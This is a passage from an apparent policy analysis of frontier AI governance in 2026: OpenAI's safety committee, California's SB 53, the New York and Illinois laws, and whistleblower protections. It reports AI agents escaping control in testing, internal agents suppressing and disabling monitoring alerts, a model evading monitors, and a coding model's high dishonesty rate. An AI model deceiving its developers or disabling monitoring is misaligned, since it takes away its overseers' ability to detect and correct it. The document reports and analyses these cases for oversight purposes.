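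Christiano's views make him unlikely to approve OpenAI's decisions without scrutiny. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he called these figures subjective. He did not think OpenAI or the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the committee's other members took these issues seriously, but stressed that his joining was not an endorsement of the company's safety practices.

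In the *OpenAI Report Card*, EyesOnOpenAI called the appointment the bare minimum and suspected that OpenAI had made it for publicity after the summer's incidents. The coalition is right about the votes on the nonprofit's board. Nine of the 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, and they could still easily outvote Kolter and Christiano if the SSC asked the full board for help against the PBC. The appointment matters more within the committee. If the membership is otherwise the same as in November 2025, two of its five members now have no seat on the PBC's board, and the chair has a colleague with deep technical knowledge.

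### Directors with business ties

Whether OpenAI meets the condition on independent directors depends on how "independent" is defined. In July 2026, it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counts six of the nine directors on both boards as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major customer.

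Whether OpenAI complies depends on the definition of an independent director, which the memorandum lets the PBC's board choose. OpenAI has not published its choice. It complies comfortably if the definition excludes only employees and managers, since Altman is the only director who is either. If the business ties of six directors also count, only three of the nine are independent and OpenAI is in breach.

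D'Angelo's position is the most relevant to safety, because he was one of the SSC's four members when the restructuring closed. EyesOnOpenAI drew attention to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreements. D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares in Cerebras. A supplier of computing power gains when OpenAI expands quickly, so a committee member who owns shares in one has a personal reason to dislike delays. There is no public evidence that this has influenced an SSC decision.

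### No mission report

The PBC seems to have missed the other deadline, for its first annual report on the mission. The report was due in late October 2026 if the year runs from the restructuring, and none appeared to be public by early December. OpenAI might argue that a report before the end of 2026 would still be on time, because the requirement doesn't specify a date.

The delay matters because the agreements do not require OpenAI to give the public any other regular account of the mission. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed a model, what resources the committee had, and how it learned of safety incidents. The group also wanted to know whether the SSC's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. The agreements do not require OpenAI to answer these questions, so even a report published on time might have contained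 little about the committee.

The committee has been quiet too. By 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators. They evidently saw the committee as a place to take such a complaint, but it is not known to have answered publicly. Christiano wrote in September that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet judge his own committee that way.

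### How California has responded

On 6 May 2026, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced a letter in which the coalition asked Bonta to review whether the nonprofit's governance and its adherence to the memorandum sufficiently protected it from conflicts of interest. The coalition also asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. It cited evidence from the Musk trial, including text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that it believed raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

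Later that month the coalition wrote again about the Cerebras contract. According to Russell, it wanted Bonta to compel OpenAI to produce documents and to find out whether the company had withheld details from his office. The memorandum's preamble makes the California Attorney General's position depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI disclosed, so proof that the company misled his office could give Bonta grounds to reopen the deal. Neither Bonta nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly to either letter.

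Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the PBC as defendants. It relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but does not allege breach of the memorandum. The choice makes sense because the memorandum sets no penalties, while the unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also avoids having to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking.

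The complaint suggests that the attorney general, too, has trouble finding out what happens inside OpenAI. The company admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But if Bonta's office held the quarterly meetings the memorandum provides for, they did not give him enough information that he didn't need subpoenas.

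## State laws that hold developers to their published safety frameworks

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made it illegal to release a frontier model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a replacement by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, but sets no minimum level of safety for those rules.

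### What California gave up after the veto

The law firm Goodwin (2025) described SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law that Newsom signed. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to comply. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for how people would use the models.

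The most important loss for a company's safety function was the ban on unreasonable risk. Under that ban, staff could have told management that a release was illegal because the model was too dangerous, even if the release followed every company policy. Under SB 53, they can call a release illegal only if it violates something the company has put in writing.

The ban would have been hard to apply, though. Evidence often leaves it unclear whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests, and a judge would have had to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable. Under SB 53, the judge has the easier task of deciding whether the company followed its published framework. The legislature knew this would not be enough on its own, and wrote in the law's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

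### Which companies and which dangers

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations count includes later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with less revenue still have to report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about new models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't need a safety framework.

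Computing power is easy to define, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A company that learned to train more efficiently could build a very capable model without reaching the threshold. Anticipating this, the legislature required the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. The state's interpretation of the threshold became important before then, after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026.

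The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
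- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition does not count a fall in share prices as damage, and it leaves out dangers from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

These numbers are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model that could help someone kill 100 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under state law without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

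### What a developer publishes and what it sends to the state

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. Some required topics concern the safety function directly. The developer must describe how it reviews test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and what internal governance ensures these processes happen. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

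A company could meet the governance requirement by describing a powerful safety committee or a panel that only advises the CEO. It doesn't have to give safety staff a veto, a budget or access to the board, but it must comply with whatever arrangement it describes.

The developer also publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and anything else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model, can serve as this report. The developer can wait to publish the report until it releases the model, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand.

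SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, because internal use does not count as "deployment." Instead, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The law gives the office no express power to demand the test results behind a summary.

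Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

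### The incidents a developer must report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

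The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to the office, which must review those from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

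The definitions leave out many events that a safety team would consider serious. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. Each of the more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of AI agents during testing would count only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved the deception described in the list.

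Deception is the only item that covers a warning sign before anyone is hurt. OpenAI disclosed a possible example in October 2026. Boone reported that the company had discovered that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI had to report this only if the agents had deceived it and their behaviour demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company makes the initial judgement on both points. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August, after the Hugging Face attack, although it had once opposed the law.

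The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California's public records law does not apply to incident reports or to summaries of risks from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, it must publish an anonymized annual overview. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be candid, but it prevents outside experts from checking whether they report what they should.

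### How a company's policy becomes a legal duty

Before 2026, an AI company that ignored its own safety policy risked little besides its reputation. SB 53 adds a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

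These laws give safety staff some leverage. If a company has written in its framework that outside experts will test every new model before release, an executive who wants to skip the test is proposing to break the law. The company's lawyers then have a reason to get involved, even if they have no opinion on how dangerous the model is. Staff can also report the breach to the attorney general, and SB 53 protects some of them when they do.

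The same executives control the framework's text, which weakens these laws. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company can also change the rules later, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let management amend the framework, release a model that the old version would have ruled out, and publish the explanation afterwards. Having to give a public reason may restrain some companies, but no official has to accept that reason.

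### Separate rules for the law at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code of practice. OpenAI has also kept its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
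|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
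| Safeguards | Adequate safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered during development at Critical | Covered "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |

The Governance Framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger, but it commits OpenAI to less. It sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its section on safeguards does not assign specific measures to each tier. OpenAI also describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, along with its tiers for forms of loss of control other than self-improvement. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

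Suppose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends against a release because it cannot rule out that the model evades monitoring, and the CEO overrules it. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI has to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. The group's recommendations inform this document "as available and appropriate". A CEO who recorded a weak justification would probably have complied. OpenAI would clearly break the framework if it recorded no justification or released a model whose risk it had itself judged unacceptable. Still, the requirement should leave a written record that the attorney general could demand in an investigation, and knowing this may make executives more careful.

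The Preparedness Framework also keeps some legal weight because of the ban on misleading statements. If OpenAI told the public it was following the framework while ignoring it, the attorney general could argue that the company had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that it made the statement in good faith.

Anthropic had separated its compliance framework from its safety policy earlier, according to Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's work. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework that defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

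In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had not adopted as its framework under SB 53. Keeping the two documents separate probably made little difference in this case. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, provided that the company published the new text and its reasons, which it did anyway.

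Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason for the change that also matters for state law. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very damaging slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

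Legal penalties could make the pressure worse, because a company that has promised to pause at a certain level of capability gains a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to conclude that its model has not reached that level. Its lawyers may also advise against making the promise. Gallagher sees Anthropic's thin compliance document as a sign that companies will respond to the law by minimising their commitments. At least at OpenAI, a more innocent explanation for keeping two documents is that the company wants its Preparedness Framework to evolve with the science and not to depend on legal definitions or computing thresholds. Safety staff at both companies now have an enforceable policy, but it demands less than the more detailed one, which is hard to enforce.

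### Alleged breaches and no public finding

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework did not exist yet. According to Fortune (2026), the Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

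OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined a high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, and Fortune reported that the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI also said the model had completed its full testing and governance process. But Gallagher points out that the company acknowledged having no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

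OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged that the model complied. It explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so outsiders could not contest it beforehand. SB 53 does not assign any public body to settle such disputes before a release.

The Midas Project made further accusations in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Forlini reported that the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September, and the models' system cards had no sections on the categories in the Governance Framework. OpenAI responded that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Governance Framework explains how its existing practices align with specific legal requirements.

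SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework, along with the results, but doesn't specifically mention publishing tiers. OpenAI may have violated that rule if it assigned tiers and kept them private, or it may have failed to follow its framework if it never assessed the models against its tiers.

OpenAI could argue that its published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework gave the public the same information in another form. That argument is fairly good for hacking, because the highest cyber tier in the Governance Framework is close to what OpenAI disclosed about Astra when it rated the model Critical. That tier describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help.

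The argument is much weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category. A tier would have been informative here because the middle tier covers models that can reliably evade many methods of detection, and OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI might have had good reasons to place Astra in the lowest tier, but the public has not seen them.

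A Google release raised a similar question. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits it to new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, in February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, then added that it had run more. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google may have released a frontier model a week before publishing the model's transparency report.

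Specific rules make a breach easier to see. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on the MASK honesty test. One week later, it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could compare the two numbers. But penalties for breaking a framework give companies a reason to leave such limits out.

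By early December 2026, neither a court nor California Attorney General Rob Bonta appeared to have issued a public finding on any of these allegations. Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack comes closest. He alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which resembles a claim that it broke its framework, but the complaint's title cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The suit followed an investigation his office had announced two months earlier, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

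The older laws let Bonta seek remedies that SB 53 does not provide. Boone reported that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53's enforcement section contains only the civil penalty, although the law leaves remedies under other laws intact. To stop a release that violated a framework, the attorney general would probably have to rely on the unfair competition law, and he would need to learn of the violation in time.

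Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalty, so four advocacy organisations also sued under the unfair competition law in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of having no realistic plan to prevent continued harm from their technology. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Tyler Whitmer, who had analysed OpenAI's restructuring.

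### Ten and a half minutes of revenue

The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. If a court imposed the maximum for each of the three violations that the Midas Project alleged over missing risk tiers, OpenAI would owe $3 million, or about half an hour of revenue.

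Delaying a model could easily cost more than the maximum penalty for a single violation. If a two-week delay reduced OpenAI's revenue by only 1% over that period, the company would lose about $19 million, or 19 times that penalty. SB 1047 would have made the maximum penalty rise with the cost of training. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or threatened public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power, or about $10 million for the cheapest of these models.

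SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. A court might treat each missing summary, or each day without one, as a separate violation, which could increase the total penalty. But it would take 500 violations at the maximum penalty to reach 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue.

A public finding could hurt a company more than the fine, because it would give other plaintiffs evidence and worry investors while the company was preparing to list its shares. Both effects depend on the attorney general bringing and winning a case, or on the company settling, and none of that appears to have happened yet under SB 53.

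### What New York and Illinois add

CSIS sees published safety frameworks as the emerging model for regulating frontier AI. New York and Illinois have enacted their own versions of California's law, and Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills. All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

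The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and replaced most of the text with rules close to California's. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York also dropped a requirement for independent audits after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

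The amended act still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience regulating large companies than an emergency services agency does.

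Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely follows the definitions and structure of the Californian law and the amended New York act. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The tech industry lobbied hard against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

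| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Separate maximum for repeat violations |

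The Illinois start dates come from Latham & Watkins, and the reporting deadline comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, which described the bill shortly before it passed. Like California, Illinois does not let people affected by a violation sue under the act.

The shorter deadlines will matter because the companies operate in all three states. From January 2027, a developer that has to report an incident to New York within three days gains little from having 15 days to report it to California. But the deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition, and the developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets it.

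The Illinois audits could help safety staff more. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance with the Governance Framework would presumably ask which tier the company had assigned to Astra and ask to see the documented justification for the release. Staff who had objected would then have someone outside the company asking about the same decision. Managers who expected those questions might take more care beforehand. But the first audits are more than a year away, and a yearly audit can easily come months after a disputed release.

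An audit against a company's own framework also has limited value if the framework requires little. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit of its compliance framework because the company designed it to be easy to pass. The essay contrasts this with financial auditing, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards that companies must follow. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI. The government would set the outcomes, and competing private bodies that it licensed and oversaw would work out the technical methods for achieving them.

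The policy writer Dean Ball has defended the present approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but it applies less to having an outside body with technical expertise set the procedures and revise them every few months. California, New York and Illinois have not created such a body.

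## Legal protection for employees who report dangers

Most of the powers described so far work only if someone outside the company learns of a problem in time. If an internal panel at OpenAI recommended against a release and the CEO went ahead anyway, neither SB 53 nor the restructuring agreement would require the company to tell California's attorney general, so employees and directors might be the only people who knew.

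Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he witnessed a safety violation there in 2022, when Microsoft deployed an OpenAI model early to a few thousand users. He believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). He also risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

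In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

### What SB 53 adds to older California law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already prohibited employers from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, and can report it to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the new law greatly expanded what this protection covers by creating new violations that employees can report. An employee at any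 level can now report that a large developer broke its safety framework, misled the public about it or failed to report an incident.

The California Legislature also added a chapter to the Labor Code that protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. These "covered employees" are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

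Covered employees can report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

A developer may not punish these disclosures, or adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents them. The ban on contracts covers only protected disclosures, so a company could apparently still ask a departing researcher to promise never to criticise it in public, as long as the agreement allowed reports to the attorney general. The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either in writing every year or through a permanent workplace notice with equivalent notices for new and remote staff.

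Large developers also need an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee who files a report receives monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. This could help a safety team considerably, because the directors hear of an objection even if the CEO would rather not mention it. At OpenAI, the reports should also reach the SSC's chair.

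Still, if a company released a model as quickly as GPT-6 Astra, a quarterly report could easily arrive after the release. LawAI also warns that companies can probably work out who wrote an anonymous report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. An employee can use the channel with a good-faith belief, but must meet the higher standard of "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation.

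An employee who sues has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking. The order stays in force during an appeal and might get a researcher's job back, but it would not delay the model's release. The judge can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

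SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply to retaliation, for which LawAI puts the state's maximum fine at $10,000 per violation. A large company therefore has more to fear from the employee's own lawsuit. Luskin (2025) objected in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages and lets companies keep arbitration agreements, which can move a dispute out of court. But employees can combine SB 53's remedies with those in other California laws.

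### Three people report the same test result

Suppose a large developer's tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen. Management leaves the result out of the report it publishes with the model. Three people know about this, and each of them tells the attorney general.

SB 53 applies to the first employee, the risk evaluator who ran the tests, because assessing such risks is the evaluator's job. The evaluator can rely on either the missing result, which probably makes the published report unlawful, or the model itself, which may pose a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 also protects the evaluator's report of the violation.

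The evaluator's position would be weaker if the company used the model only internally, because there would be no public report to challenge and the evaluator might not know what the company had told the state. To be protected for reporting the danger alone, the evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Inconclusive biology tests like Anthropic's would make that hard to judge, and the evaluator's career would depend on the judgement.

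An engineer who maintains the training software and saw the result on an internal dashboard is probably not a covered employee, though the wording is ambiguous. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because model theft can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks.

Even if SB 53's new protection does not apply to the engineer, section 1102.5 does, because leaving out the result probably violated the law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for other employees. If management had instead published the result accurately and released the model with weak safeguards that its framework allowed, there might have been no violation to report. In that case, the engineer would have no protection under either law for warning the attorney general, though the evaluator would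 still be protected.

A contracted red-teamer, hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses, generally has no protection under either law because both cover only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who worked full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Otherwise, the company could end the contract, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that it can also cut off an outside tester's access to the model. A tester in New York would have more protection because the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of public danger.

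Even a protected report may not lead to action. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger breaks no law. His agreement with OpenAI gives him a stronger basis to intervene at that company, and an employee could tell him if management refused to follow an order from the SSC. But breaching that agreement does not in itself violate SB 53, so an employee who reported a breach would be better protected if the report also described a catastrophic risk or a violation of a statute.

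### The argument over who should qualify

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected many more people. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that covered employees and contractors of large developers. Early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that investigated the changes. In June 2025, an expert panel convened by Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

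The legislature narrowed the definition between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before it passed the bill. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office would not say who was involved in individual edits.

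Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, argued that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. LawAI similarly criticizes the 50-person threshold for a catastrophic risk. Neither an expected 49 deaths nor hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents would qualify, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to one person. Luskin also objected that SB 53 leaves out risks from lawful activities of the federal government, which have included testing atomic bombs in Nevada.

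Under SB 53, a covered employee can report the danger from a foreseeable catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press's comparison of whistleblower laws incorrectly lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs. The law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which jobs qualify for protection and does not limit what those employees may report. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof of how many people would die.

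Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower definition as a compromise. He said that protecting too many people would raise the risk that some would use the law unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Wiener called it a "very bold new step" to protect employees who report a dangerous practice that may be legal. The San Francisco Public Press replied that laws for aviation, cars and railways had protected such employees for years, and contractors too.

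SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company, but not leaks to the press, which weakens Gandhi's point about trade secrets. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing them with other parts of government. A better defence of the law is that safety staff are the most likely to understand a dangerous test result, and that every employee can still report violations under the older law. Neither argument justifies excluding contractors who do the same testing as employees.

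### European protection covers more people

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, the self-employed, shareholders, board members and volunteers, even after the working relationship ends. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI considers important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act, and the European Commission said this protection would begin on 2 August 2026.

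A contracted red-teamer in Paris who reported a suspected breach would therefore have protection that the same tester in San Francisco would lack. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it does not protect people who report a danger that involves no such breach, whereas SB 53 protects covered employees who do. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for instance if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

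Since November 2025, whistleblowers have been able to write directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, through an online tool. They can stay anonymous, write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. California's nearest equivalent is the attorney general's all-purpose whistleblower hotline, which passes reports to whichever authority seems appropriate.

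People anywhere can report through the European tool, but protection against retaliation comes from the member states' laws. If a company fired an employee in San Francisco for writing to the AI Office, that employee would probably have to rely on California law. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of state and federal law, so a report of a breach of the AI Act alone might not be protected.

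### The federal bill is still waiting

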